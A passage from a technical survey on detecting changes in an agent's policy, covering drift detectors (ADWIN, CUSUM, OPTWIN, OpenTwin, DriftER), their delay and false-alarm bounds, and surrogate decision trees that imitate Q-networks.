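This is the Hoeffding bound again, with m in place of the number of observations. Because m is always less than the size of the smaller part, a few new decisions can't outweigh a long history. Dividing δ by n corrects for testing many cuts. A faster version, ADWIN2, saves memory by storing only summaries of the window in blocks, with longer blocks for older data, and it tests only the cuts between blocks.

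Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees, both for a single time step. If the true average has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at most δ. If some cut divides the window into two parts whose true averages differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ.

A per-step guarantee allows many false alarms over a long run. With δ = 0.002, a common default in software, and a test after each of a million decisions, the theorem allows up to 2,000 false alarms on average. To lower that limit to one, the observer has to set δ to one in a million.

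The extra caution adds fairly little delay, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Suppose the window holds 10,000 decisions when the mismatch rate jumps from 5% to 20%. With the default δ of 0.002, the difference typically exceeds ε_cut after about 390 new decisions. With δ at one in a million, it takes about 580. Small changes lengthen the delay much more. A rise to 10% takes about 5,300 decisions with the default δ. A rise to 6% would go undetected with so short a history, because each part of the window would need more than 100,000 decisions.

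ADWIN is so slow here because the Hoeffding bound allows for the most variable stream possible, which would have a mismatch rate of 50%. A stream with a rate of 5% has less than half the standard deviation. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a threshold that accounts for the variance in the window, and popular software uses it. This threshold cuts the delay for the jump to 20% from about 390 decisions to about 190, but it relies on a normal approximation, so the proof no longer strictly applies.

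### The shortest possible delay

How much better could a detector be? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice of an alarm rule as an optimization problem. The aim is to make the delay as short as possible, in the worst case over the time of the change and everything observed before it, while keeping the average time between false alarms at γ or more. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first theory of its kind. Lorden showed that for large γ, no rule can have a delay much below

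ln γ / D

and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when the distributions before and after the change are both known.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence for the change that each new decision provides. For a mismatch rate that goes from p to q, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

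Detection speed is limited because a detector must accumulate ln γ units of evidence to keep false alarms γ observations apart, and it gains D units per observation (Itkin, 2026, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*).

For a jump from 5% to 20%, D is 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) = 0.140. With one false alarm per million decisions, ln γ is 13.8, so the shortest possible average delay is about 100 decisions. The table gives the same calculation for smaller changes.

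| New mismatch rate | Evidence per decision (D) | Delay at one false alarm per thousand | Delay at one false alarm per million | The same, if rates up to 6% are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| 10% | 0.021 | 330 | 670 | 1,200 |
| 6% | 0.001 | 7,000 | 14,000 | no alarm wanted |

Detecting a rise of one percentage point in the mismatch rate takes about 20 times as long as detecting a rise of five, but making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. An observer who finds the delays too long will therefore gain little by accepting more false alarms. A better-fitting surrogate helps more, because with a normal mismatch rate of 1% instead of 5%, detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 3,500 decisions instead of 14,000.

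The last column covers the case where any average up to some tolerance counts as normal. This case matters because the normal rate is rarely known exactly, and an observer may not care about small deviations from it. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower limit on the delay for this case, with the tolerance replacing the old rate in the formula for D. They also construct a detector that reaches this limit as γ grows, without knowing either rate in advance. In the example, accepting rates up to 6% adds only about 20 decisions to the delay when the new rate is 20%, but almost doubles the delay when the new rate is 10%.

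### Mismatches that come in clusters

None of these figures holds for an agent whose decisions depend strongly on one another. In the CUSUM example, ten mismatches in a row add 13.9 to the sum, just over the threshold of 13.8. If decisions were independent, a given run of ten would consist entirely of mismatches about once in ten trillion cases. But a robot that makes ten decisions a second can trigger an alarm by spending one second in a position where the surrogate is wrong, even though the policy has not changed. The rate of false alarms then depends on how often the robot gets into such positions, and the calculated figure of one per million does not apply.

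The other detectors also treat dependent decisions as independent. Suppose decisions come in blocks of ten that either all match or all mismatch. The true standard deviation of the mismatch rate is then √10, or about 3.2, times the value that DDM calculates, so its alarm level of three calculated standard deviations is less than one true standard deviation. ADWIN's bound fails too, because it counts each block as ten independent observations instead of one.

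The observer can treat each block as a single observation, which restores the guarantees but multiplies the delays by about ten. The jump to 20% would then take around 1,000 decisions to detect. Detection may take even longer if each observation is a whole episode.

The theory is a poor guide to how much correlation matters in a particular case. Itkin tested how quickly detectors flag that a language model has begun to make things up, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's lower limit on the delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Counting the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to a score that captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. Successive scores were strongly correlated,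 but the standard correction for this predicted delays about ten times too long, because the alarms came before the correlations had time to take effect.

The safest way to set a threshold is therefore to run the detector on recorded episodes of a policy known not to have changed, and count the alarms. The false alarm rate per token or decision is much lower than the rate per text or episode. Itkin's texts were about 120 tokens long, so limiting false alarms to 1% of texts required a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. For an agent with episodes of 200 decisions, the same limit means about one false alarm per 20,000 decisions.

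### Measured delays and false alarms

In their November 2026 benchmark, Iovine and colleagues ranked detectors across all their data sets. ADWIN found the true drifts most reliably and was among the fastest, along with CUSUM, HDDM and SEED, but ADWIN also gave more false alarms than most. Page-Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but reacted more slowly to the drifts they found.

*What Changed?* (2026) reports much less favorable results for DDM. With default settings, DDM's false-alarm rate was 0.65, against 0.13 for Page-Hinkley. Both missed 5% of the drifts. DDM detected the rest after 21 to 660 examples, and Page-Hinkley after 90 to 690. The paper then tuned each detector on streams without drift, aiming for no false alarms. DDM gave false alarms at every setting tried, and the problem of the lucky start may be one reason. Page-Hinkley reached zero only with a threshold so high that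 it missed every drift in SEA, a widely used artificial stream. ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in SEA. An anytime-valid test based on betting gave no false alarms, but its delays were 20% longer.

Even after this adjustment, the detectors that monitor errors raised alarms on a stream where only the inputs had changed. A stricter threshold therefore does not eliminate false alarms when an agent enters unfamiliar states.

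In *OPTWIN*, Tosi and Theobald compared their detector with five older ones. OPTWIN also splits a window into an older and a newer part, but calculates the best place for the split from the window's length alone. It then tests whether the average or the spread of the errors has changed. The setting ρ is the smallest change, relative to the normal spread, that OPTWIN must detect. The table shows averages over seven kinds of artificial stream, with 30 runs of each. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts that were found.

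| Detector | Average delay (examples) | False alarms per run | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 132 | 4.4 | 67% |
| DDM | 569 | 0.7 | 86% |
| EDDM | 1,128 | 8.2 | 49% |
| STEPD | 197 | 34.9 | 30% |
| ECDD | 132 | 67.2 | 37% |
| OPTWIN, ρ = 0.1 | 156 | 0.2 | 95% |
| OPTWIN, ρ = 0.5 | 121 | 0.2 | 95% |
| OPTWIN, ρ = 1.0 | 414 | 0.3 | 89% |

These figures help reconcile the other two studies. DDM gave far fewer false alarms than most of the other detectors, but it still averaged more than one for every two runs.

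The comparison somewhat favors OPTWIN, because the other detectors ran with default settings and nobody adjusted them all to the same rate of false alarms. Tosi and Theobald note that a detector with many false alarms has a better chance of an early detection, so ECDD's short delay is not much of an advantage. OPTWIN's theoretical guarantee is also weak, because it allows a 1% chance of a false alarm at every step. On a stream of 100,000 examples that would be up to 1,000 false alarms, so the support for OPTWIN comes from its results on these streams and not from proof. Its test for spread doesn't help on a stream of mismatches, because when every value is 0 or 1, the average determines the spread. The test would help if the observer recorded a finer measure, such as the Q-value lost at each disagreement.

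In a second experiment, Tosi and Theobald monitored the loss of a neural network that classified images, and swapped the labels of two classes four times. ADWIN gave 15 alarms, 11 of them false, while OPTWIN gave five, one of them false. Each alarm started a round of retraining, so the run took longer with ADWIN (945 seconds) than with OPTWIN (781 seconds).

Their results also show why a model's accuracy is a bad way to judge a detector. On two real data sets, a simple classifier that restarted after every alarm was most accurate with ECDD, the detector with the most false alarms. ECDD raised 426 alarms on the electricity price data, more than twice as many as any other detector. Frequent restarts keep a model up to date whether or not the data have changed, but that detector would be useless to someone who has to investigate each alarm. The original tests of DDM have the same limitation,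 since they mostly measured the accuracy of the retrained model.

### OpenTwin: evidence that can be checked at any time

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem much like keeping a surrogate current. It maintains a digital twin of a mobile phone network, a simulation kept in line with the real network so that operators can test control programs on it. A detector monitors how far the twin's output deviates from the network's measurements, and an alarm triggers a refit of the twin.

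The detector first expresses the deviation as z, the number of standard deviations above its normal average. For an assumed shift of d standard deviations, it multiplies the evidence so far by exp(d·z − d²/2) at each step. It does this for several values of d and averages the results, so nobody has to guess the size of the shift. It raises an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. If nothing has changed, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 0.1%, however often one checks.

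In simulations, the average delay was 68.9 samples for a shift of half a standard deviation and 2.5 samples for a shift of three standard deviations. For normally distributed data, the limit is ln(1,000)/D, where D = d²/2 and d is the shift in standard deviations, which gives about 55 and 1.5 samples. The detector gave no false alarms in two million simulated steps without a change.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much repeated checking increases false alarms. They set each detector to a 5% risk of a false alarm and ran it for 5,000 samples without drift. A conventional test gave a false alarm in 4.8% of runs when they checked it only at the end, but in 51% when they checked it at every step. Their own detector stayed at 2.3%.

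An observer of a policy can't copy this design unchanged, because its guarantee requires large upward jumps in the deviation to be rare. If the normal mismatch rate is 5%, a single mismatch is already 4.4 standard deviations above the average. With an assumed shift of 1, the evidence would then almost triple at each step on average, even though nothing was changing. The bets on a frozen surrogate avoid this problem because they are designed for values between fixed limits.

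Long quiet periods slow this detector down, just as they slow the bets on a split. The bound on the delay covers only a change that comes just after the detector starts afresh. After 1,000 quiet samples, the evidence for a shift of half a standard deviation would need roughly another 1,000 samples to recover. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its sum fall below zero. Ram and Ramdas describe a similar remedy for anytime-valid tests, called an e-detector, which starts a new test at every step and adds up the evidence from all of them. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the probability of ever having one.

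Zhang and colleagues made eight deliberate changes to the traffic on a test network, with one report per second. The detector caught five of them one report after they began, and it also caught an unplanned failure. It missed the other three changes, one of which came while the twin was already being refitted. In the other two cases, a component that continually corrects the twin's output adapted to the change by itself, so the deviation never grew large enough to trigger the detector. An updated surrogate can hide a change in policy in the same way.

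### One detector for each leaf

When a policy changes in only a few situations, an alarm on the overall mismatch rate comes late. Suppose 5% of an agent's decisions fall in one leaf of the surrogate tree, and the policy switches to a different action there. The overall mismatch rate rises from 5% to just under 10%, which takes at least about 730 decisions to detect at one false alarm per million decisions. Within the leaf, nearly every decision is now a mismatch. Five mismatches are enough evidence there, and they occur within about 100 of the agent's decisions.

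Whether having 40 leaves in a tree raises the false alarm rate depends on how the observer sets the limit. Each decision falls in exactly one leaf, so if every leaf has at most one false alarm per million of its own decisions, the whole tree also has at most about one per million. But the risks add up when each detector has a fixed risk of ever giving a false alarm, as anytime-valid tests do. Forty such tests with a risk of 0.1% each have a combined risk of up to 4%. To bring the total back to 0.1%, each test's wealth must reach 40,000 instead of 1,000 before it raises an alarm, which makes the delay about 50% longer.

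The risk of a false alarm also adds up when several detectors monitor the same decisions. An observer who monitors 20 input features separately has 20 chances of a false alarm at every decision. The risk also adds up along each path of a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, since every example passes through one node on each level. Bifet and Gavaldà (2009), in *Adaptive learning from evolving data streams*, chose detectors with proven guarantees for this tree to extend those guarantees to the whole tree. But a bound for each detector at each step still allows many false alarms in a large tree over a long run. Here too, a stricter threshold adds fairly little delay. For 20 detectors with a combined limit of one false alarm per million decisions, the shortest possible delay grows by about 22%.

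The harm from a false alarm depends on what the program does next. In *Learning in Dynamic Environments*, the tree deletes the entire subtree below a node where it detects a change, so a false alarm near the root would destroy most of a readable surrogate. The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree only starts to grow a replacement, so a false alarm wastes some computing time.

Separate detectors need separate baselines, and a rarely visited leaf provides little data for estimating one. If a leaf has produced ten mismatches in 200 decisions, its true mismatch rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 8%. A detector that takes 5% as the normal rate will give false alarms if the true rate is 8%. The observer can wait for more data or set a tolerance above the estimate, but either choice delays detection.

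OpenTwin avoids multiple alarms by combining all its measurements into one weighted score. This works well when a change affects many measurements, but it dilutes the evidence of a change that affects only one. Ram and Ramdas mention a compromise from research on sensor networks, which is to calculate each sensor's evidence separately and then combine the results before raising any alarm. In a tree, this would preserve strong evidence from a single leaf and still let weak evidence from several leaves add up to an alarm.

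## Trees that imitate a Q-network as it plays or trains

A recorded decision shows which action an agent chose, but not how close the choice was. If the policy comes from a Q-network, a neural network that outputs a Q-value for every action, an observer with access to the network can record those values too. A surrogate fitted to them shows how much the Q-values of two actions differ, and so how much worse the surrogate's choice is, by the network's estimate, when the two disagree. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, presented what they believe was the first such surrogate for deep reinforcement learning. They designed it to learn from a stream while the network plays.

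### Linear equations in the leaves

A Linear Model U-Tree sorts states by tests on their features, like other decision trees, but each leaf holds a linear equation instead of a fixed answer:

Q(s, a) ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_J s_J

Here s₁ to s_J are the features of the state, and the weights w belong to the leaf. Each action has its own tree, so a cart-pole agent, which has two actions, needs two trees. The surrogate chooses the action whose tree gives the highest value. The trees are smaller with equations in their leaves, because one equation can cover a slope that a tree with constant leaves would have to approximate in many small steps.

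The program processes the stream in batches. It passes each example down the tree for the action taken and stores it at the leaf with the network's Q-value. It then adjusts the weights of each leaf's equation by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the equation's predictions and the network's Q-values. If this improves a leaf too little, the program looks for a way to split the leaf.

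The program chooses a split by calculating how much the Q-values vary within each group a test would create. Suppose a leaf holds four examples with values of 10, 12, 30 and 32, which have a variance of 101. A test that separates the two low values from the two high ones leaves a variance of 1 in each group. A test that pairs 10 with 30 and 12 with 32 leaves a variance of 100 in each, so the program chooses the first test. The new leaves start with their parent's weights and then adapt separately. Liu and colleagues also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of examples, and the simpler variance calculation worked well.

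Unlike a Hoeffding tree, a U-Tree has no statistical bound that limits splits made by chance. It also never removes a split. But gradient descent keeps adjusting the equations in its leaves to the newest data, so the leaves could in principle follow a changing policy even if the splits stayed the same.

### Learning from recorded training and from live play

Liu and colleagues obtained their data in two ways. In "experience training", they recorded the states and actions from the network's whole training run and fitted the surrogate afterwards. In "active play", the finished network played, and the surrogate learned from the resulting stream of data. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero during active play, so the early data covered states the network itself would avoid.

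In both cases the Q-values came from the finished network, even for states from the first minutes of training. The network did not change during live play either, so the experiments tested whether a tree can learn a fixed policy from a stream of data, not whether it can follow a changing one.

The three tasks were the cart-pole, Mountain Car and Flappy Bird. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and loses a point for every step, up to 200. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and sees only images. The comparison included CART and M5, two conventional tree learners that need all their data stored, and FIMT (Fast Incremental Model Tree), a relative of the Hoeffding tree that predicts numbers. FIMT also has linear leaves and can detect changes in its data stream. The errors in the table are average absolute differences from the network's Q-values,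 and the scores come from games in which the surrogate chose the actions.

| Model | Data | Mountain Car: error | Leaves | Score | Cart-pole: error | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | – | – | −126 | – | – | 175.5 |
| CART | Recorded training | 0.28 | 1,772 | −157 | 16.0 | 55,531 | 100.5 |
| M5, linear leaves | Recorded training | 0.18 | 240 | −179 | 19.1 | 155 | 50.0 |
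| U-Tree | Recorded training | 0.47 | 621 | −155 | 13.8 | 658 | 145.8 |
| FIMT | Live play | 3.74 | 1,021 | −189 | 32.7 | 2,195 | 40.5 |
| U-Tree | Live play | 0.48 | 453 | −150 | 14.2 | 416 | 147.9 |

In live play, the U-Tree was much more accurate than FIMT and had less than half as many leaves. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the U-Tree's batch updates, since FIMT updates its tree after every example. On Flappy Bird, the U-Tree had 229 leaves after live play and scored 103.3, compared with 123.4 for the network. FIMT was impractical on the game's images, needing 29 minutes and 10.8 GB of memory for ten examples.

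The U-Tree's error on Mountain Car settled within about 5,000 examples. On the other two tasks, the error fluctuated but came close to its best level within 30,000 examples. That is fast enough for a policy that an operator replaces once a week, but slow for a policy in training. With one update every four steps, a common setting, the network would go through 7,500 updates over those 30,000 examples. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update could change the preferred action in a tenth of all states, so a tree that learns at this speed might describe a mixture of outdated policies.

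### Accurate values and poor play

M5 had the lowest error on Mountain Car but played worse than the U-Tree, whose error was two and a half times as large. Similarly, a variant of FIMT with adaptive filters in its leaves had smaller errors than plain FIMT in live play on both Mountain Car and the cart-pole, but scored lower on both.

One reason is that the choice of action depends only on which value is highest. Suppose a network assigns 50 to "left" and 51 to "right". A surrogate that outputs 60 and 61 is off by 10 on both but still chooses "right", while one that outputs 50.6 and 50.4 is off by only 0.6 on each and chooses "left". One wrong choice can end the game when the pole is about to fall.

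Another reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the network took many bad actions early in training, so the recorded history is full of situations that a competent agent rarely gets into. CART and M5 fit all of this history equally, and in play they tended to choose badly at critical moments, such as when the pole was tilting fast to one side. The U-Tree fits recent examples more closely, and these came from a better agent. Liu and colleagues say FIMT relied too heavily on recent data, adapting only to the latest input and never building adequate equations.

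The values were all up to date, so only the selection of states still reflected the old behavior. An observer working from an ordinary log has a worse problem. The log also contains the actions the policy chose at the time, so a surrogate fitted to all of it would average over old and new decisions. If the observer can still query the policy, running it again on the old states replaces the outdated actions, but the selection of states is still outdated.

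The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Liu and colleagues did not fit CART or M5 to data from the finished network's play, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the method. On the cart-pole, the U-Tree also had the lowest error, so its better play there may come from a better fit.

A low score is a warning that a surrogate's errors may fall on the states that matter most, even if the surrogate never has to play. The average error in Q-values doesn't reveal this, and it doesn't give the mismatch rate, which a drift detector would need and which Liu and colleagues do not report. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) requires the surrogate, during fitting, to give actions similar probabilities to the original policy and to perform similarly.

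### Q-BSP trees

Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*. When they selected trees only for accurate Q-values, the errors were very small but the rewards were low, because competing actions had almost equal values in some crucial states. They therefore added a second criterion, which compares how the trees and the network rank the actions.

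Their Q-BSP (binary space partitioning) trees also use one tree per action. A test can combine two features, as in 4x₁ + 7x₂ > 4, which gives a diagonal boundary that an ordinary tree would have to approximate with a staircase. When a new batch arrives, the program works down the tree. At each level it makes several altered copies, where it may split a leaf, redraw a boundary or delete a node and everything below it. It scores the copies for accuracy and ranking, picks one at random, favoring higher scores, and continues from that copy.

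Unlike U-Trees, Q-BSP trees can therefore revise a high-level test after the branches below it have grown, which an observer of a changing policy would need. The random draw is a drawback for that observer because it can change the tree even when the network has not changed.

On the cart-pole, the Q-BSP trees had 45 leaves and an average error of 2.2, and they reached the maximum score of 200, slightly above the network's 194.9. On Mountain Car, they had 68 leaves and scored −142, against −130 for the network. Their error on Mountain Car was 0.46, almost the same as the U-Tree's, so the improvement over the U-Tree was in size and score. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had no access to the U-Tree program and took its figures from the 2018 paper. The networks also differed, so part of the large improvement on the cart-pole may come from a network that was easier to copy. Like Liu and colleagues,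 they imitated a fully trained network.

The two studies also differ on which features matter most in the cart-pole task. In the U-Trees, the angle of the pole had nearly four times the influence of any other feature, which Liu and colleagues say matches the common understanding of the task. In the Q-BSP trees, the angle had the least influence, as it did in the network they copied. The networks may have relied on different features, or the measures of influence may not be comparable. Anyone tracking feature influence over time should at least use the same measure throughout.

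### XDQN: a surrogate inside the training loop

*XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) fits its surrogate while the Q-network is still learning. It builds on DQN, the standard algorithm for training Q-networks. Each DQN update needs a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training becomes unstable if the network itself supplies that value, so DQN takes it from an older copy, the target network, and refreshes the copy at intervals. XDQN replaces this copy with a surrogate. At each refresh, it fits a new surrogate to the network's current Q-values instead of copying the network's weights.

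They tested it on air traffic over Spain on three busy days in 2019. Each of roughly 6,700 flights is an agent that can delay its departure by 0 to 10 minutes at each step to avoid overcrowded parts of the airspace. An agent's state has 81 features, and all agents share one network.

Training lasted 1,600 episodes, and the surrogate was refreshed every nine episodes, producing about 177 surrogates. Each was trained from scratch on the latest 4.5 million records. With 7,000 agents and 1,440 steps per episode, that is less than half an episode, so very old behavior had no influence. The surrogate did not change between refreshes, while the network kept learning.

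Averaged over all refreshes, the surrogate and the network chose the same action in 88%, 82% and 91% of states on the three days. The Q-values were around 200, and the surrogate's average error in them ranged from 0.2 to 2.1, depending on the action. The surrogate therefore chose a different action from the network in 9% to 18% of states, even though its average Q-value errors were about 1% or less.

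Such a high normal rate makes changes harder to detect. By Lorden's limit, a rise from 18% to 23% takes at least about 1,700 independent decisions to detect at one false alarm per million, compared with 670 for a rise from 5% to 10%. Kontogiannis and Vouros do not report how far agreement falls during the nine episodes between refreshes, which would have shown how quickly a surrogate goes out of date. The policy may not have changed much, because training started from a network that had already learned on several days of traffic, including two of the three test days.

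The surrogate is a gradient boosting model, which adds up many trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The trees can be up to 45 levels deep, and Kontogiannis and Vouros concede that this structure makes explanation very difficult. They also tried trees with linear leaves, like those of Liu and colleagues, but these had very large errors and failed completely at the task.

Kontogiannis and Vouros chart how much each feature contributes to the Q-values, rather than showing the trees themselves. The chart covers eight features at five points in training, from episode 360 to episode 1,600. Most contributions rise or fall steadily, including those of a flight's accumulated delay and its take-off time. Of the results on Q-network surrogates here, this comes closest to a readable record of a policy in training. It shows whether the network came to rely more or less on a feature,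 but not which decisions changed as a result.

XDQN also changes the network it describes, because the surrogate supplies the training targets. The effect on performance was small. With XDQN, 39.0, 6.0 and 7.0 overcrowded periods remained on the three days, compared with 38.4, 4.6 and 4.8 with ordinary DQN. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning via online mimicking* (Makris, 2025) extended the idea to continuous actions and also trained the network to agree with its surrogate. The two ended up closely aligned, but the network's policy differed significantly from the one that the same algorithm learned alone, and the difference was larger on harder tasks. Part of the fidelity in such a system comes from moving the policy towards the surrogate. An outside observer can't change the policy this way, and a developer who does may get worse performance.

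### Readability on larger tasks

The best Q-BSP tree for the cart-pole had 45 leaves, while the tree of Bastani and colleagues earned the full reward with two leaves. Their tree only had to copy the choice of action, which switches at a boundary, whereas a tree for Q-values also has to copy how the values vary on either side. An observer who wants a readable surrogate is therefore better off fitting the tree to actions and recording the Q-values separately to weigh disagreements between the tree and the network.

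Even trees for actions become large on harder tasks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies to expert networks. To compare their readability without human readers, they translated each policy into plain step-by-step code. They measured the time to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a single decision, and the size of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but a small network could give a smaller program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Some fairly simple policies solved the game Pong, where the state has 20 features, but none solved Seaquest, where it has 180. The number of features was the best predictor of both computation time and program size.

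Kohler and colleagues also found that surrogates play better if the expert labels the states the surrogate reaches as well as those the expert reaches. This teaches the surrogate to recover from its own mistakes, which a monitor does not need to do.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves. That was enough for the cart-pole, where the tree scored 488 out of 500. But the tree scored well below its network on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (5,023 against 8,898), and on the walking robot Walker2d (1,815 against 3,917). Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves was too low for these tasks, although 1,024 leaves are far too many to read. A tree with constant leaves also can't produce more distinct actions than it has leaves, which is a handicap when a robot has to set continuous forces. *ORCAID* (2026)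 addresses this with linear equations in the leaves, as in the U-Trees, and then merges regions of the tree to get fewer and simpler rules.

Ringer and Tokic shrink their trees by removing the nodes that the agent passes through least often. After each cut, they run the tree again and undo the cut if the reward has dropped too far. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes turned out to be essential. On a version of Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward, a tree with 126 leaves earned 62%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. The results varied so much between episodes that some of these differences may be due to chance.

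Pruning by reward suits a tree that will replace the network, but it can make a surrogate less faithful. On another version of Lunar Lander, the unpruned tree scored 233 and its network scored 149, so the two evidently behaved differently even before pruning. A monitor should accept a cut only if the tree still agrees with the policy. One step in the pruning method is always safe because it removes a test only when both branches lead to the same action, which changes no predictions.

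Agreement on actions does not reliably predict reward either. *ReShap* reports a tree for Lunar Lander that agreed with its network in 78% of states but earned 46% of its reward. A logistic regression, which is a simpler surrogate, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198% of the network's reward. The trees did better on Ms. Pac-Man, where they matched the reward of two networks almost exactly. *ReShap* fitted them to all the states that the networks visited, whereas its 2025 forerunner, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, had fitted its surrogates to just 36 states near the boundaries between actions.

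Those trees are only partly readable. They test 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. Nobody knows what these features mean, so a reader can't check a test such as "feature 13 is above 0.81" against the game. The printed trees stop at the third level, while the reported results come from the full trees. In a readability test, fifty people traced a tree's decision in four states. The feature values in the questions run into the thousands, which fits the 2025 tree but not the new one, so the study probably tested the older tree.

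The most readable trees in *ReShap* consist of a single leaf. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and one of its Road Runner agents did so in all 278,159. A tree that always predicts that action has a fidelity of 100%. If a policy chooses one action in 90% of states, a single leaf already reaches 90% fidelity, so a fidelity figure means little without the share of the most common action.

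If a policy collapsed in this way during training, the mismatch rate of an updated surrogate would eventually fall to zero, and a monitor that checked only for lasting increases would miss the collapse. But a newly fitted tree would shrink to one leaf, so anyone who read it could see the collapse.

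## DriftER: noticing that an opponent has changed strategy

A player in a repeated game can rarely record the opponent's Q-values or ask what the opponent would do in a situation that hasn't come up, so the player has to model the opponent from its past moves. *Opponent Modeling against Non-stationary Strategies* (Hernandez-Leal, 2015) studies opponents that have several fixed strategies and can switch between them in any round without notice. The player has to learn a model of the current strategy, work out the best response, and notice when the model no longer fits. The player's own moves also affect what it observes, because the opponent reacts to them.

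A common test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns nothing. The experiments mostly use three fixed strategies as opponents. Bully always defects. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects. The best response is to defect against Bully, cooperate with tit-for-tat and play Pavlov against Pavlov.

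### Turning an opponent into a decision process

If the opponent's strategy is fixed and depends only on recent moves, the player can treat the opponent as part of the environment and describe it with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states, the player's actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. If a state consists of both players' last moves, the prisoner's dilemma has four states and two actions. The player estimates the probabilities by counting:

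T(s, a, s′) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the player took action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to state s′. A standard algorithm then calculates the most profitable action in each state.

The earliest method in this line of work, MDP4.5, used decision trees. Hernandez-Leal, Munoz de Cote and Sucar, in *Strategic Interactions among Agents with Bounded Rationality*, learned trees from the other agent's play, turned them into an MDP and solved it. The method resembles imitating a network with a surrogate tree. *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) points out that decision trees are unstable on small data sets, and a player who needs a model after 30 rounds has little data. Later methods count transitions directly, which loses little readability in the prisoner's dilemma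 because an MDP with four states fits in a small diagram.

MDP-CL (for "continuous learning") adds a way to detect when an opponent switches strategy. The player makes random moves for w rounds, learns an MDP from them and then plays the best response. Every w rounds, the player learns a second MDP from the latest play and compares it with the first, which is kept fixed as a reference. If the two differ by more than a threshold κ, the player discards both and starts again with random moves.

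The weakness of MDP-CL is its two settings, w and κ. If the opponent switches strategy just after a comparison, MDP-CL doesn't check for the change until almost w rounds later. A shorter window reduces this delay, but each model is then built from less data, so the two models differ more by chance and κ needs adjusting too.

### How DriftER raises an alarm

DriftER, short for "drift based on error rate", needs no second model. In *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) describe a cycle that begins with a learning phase, which gives the player an MDP and a best response. In every later round, the player predicts the next state, which can be just the opponent's next move, and records whether the prediction was right. As in the Drift Detection Method, the alarm depends on the error rate.

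After i predictions with an error rate of p̂, the player calculates the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, using a formula called the Wilson score:

f_upper = ( p̂ + z²/2i + z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/i + z²/4i² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/i ), with z = 1.96

If this upper limit has risen in each of the last n rounds, DriftER flags a change in the opponent's strategy, discards the model and returns to the learning phase.

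Suppose 10 of 100 predictions were wrong, which gives an upper limit of 17.4%. If the next prediction is wrong, the limit rises to 18.5%, and if it is right, the limit falls to 17.3%. At any error rate below 100%, a wrong prediction raises the limit and a right one lowers it. When there is one prediction per round, n rises in a row are therefore the same as n wrong predictions in a row, and the confidence interval has no effect on the alarm. One advantage is that DriftER, unlike the Drift Detection Method, is not slowed down by a long stable period.

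### What the detection theorem covers

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues assume that the opponent doesn't switch strategies during the learning phase and that, in each round, it explores or makes a mistake with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, they prove that if the limit has risen n times in a row, with n of order log δ / log ε, DriftER detects the switch with probability 1 − δ.

If mistakes are independent and the model is otherwise correct, the probability that n given predictions all fail by accident is at most εⁿ. This bound falls to δ when n = log δ / log ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, n is 3.

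The theorem concerns false alarms in only one particular run of n rounds, and a long game contains many such runs. With ε = 0.1 and n = 3, three accidental errors in a row occur about once every 1,100 rounds. The theorem also sets no limit on the delay in detecting a change, which depends on how many predictions become wrong under the new strategy.

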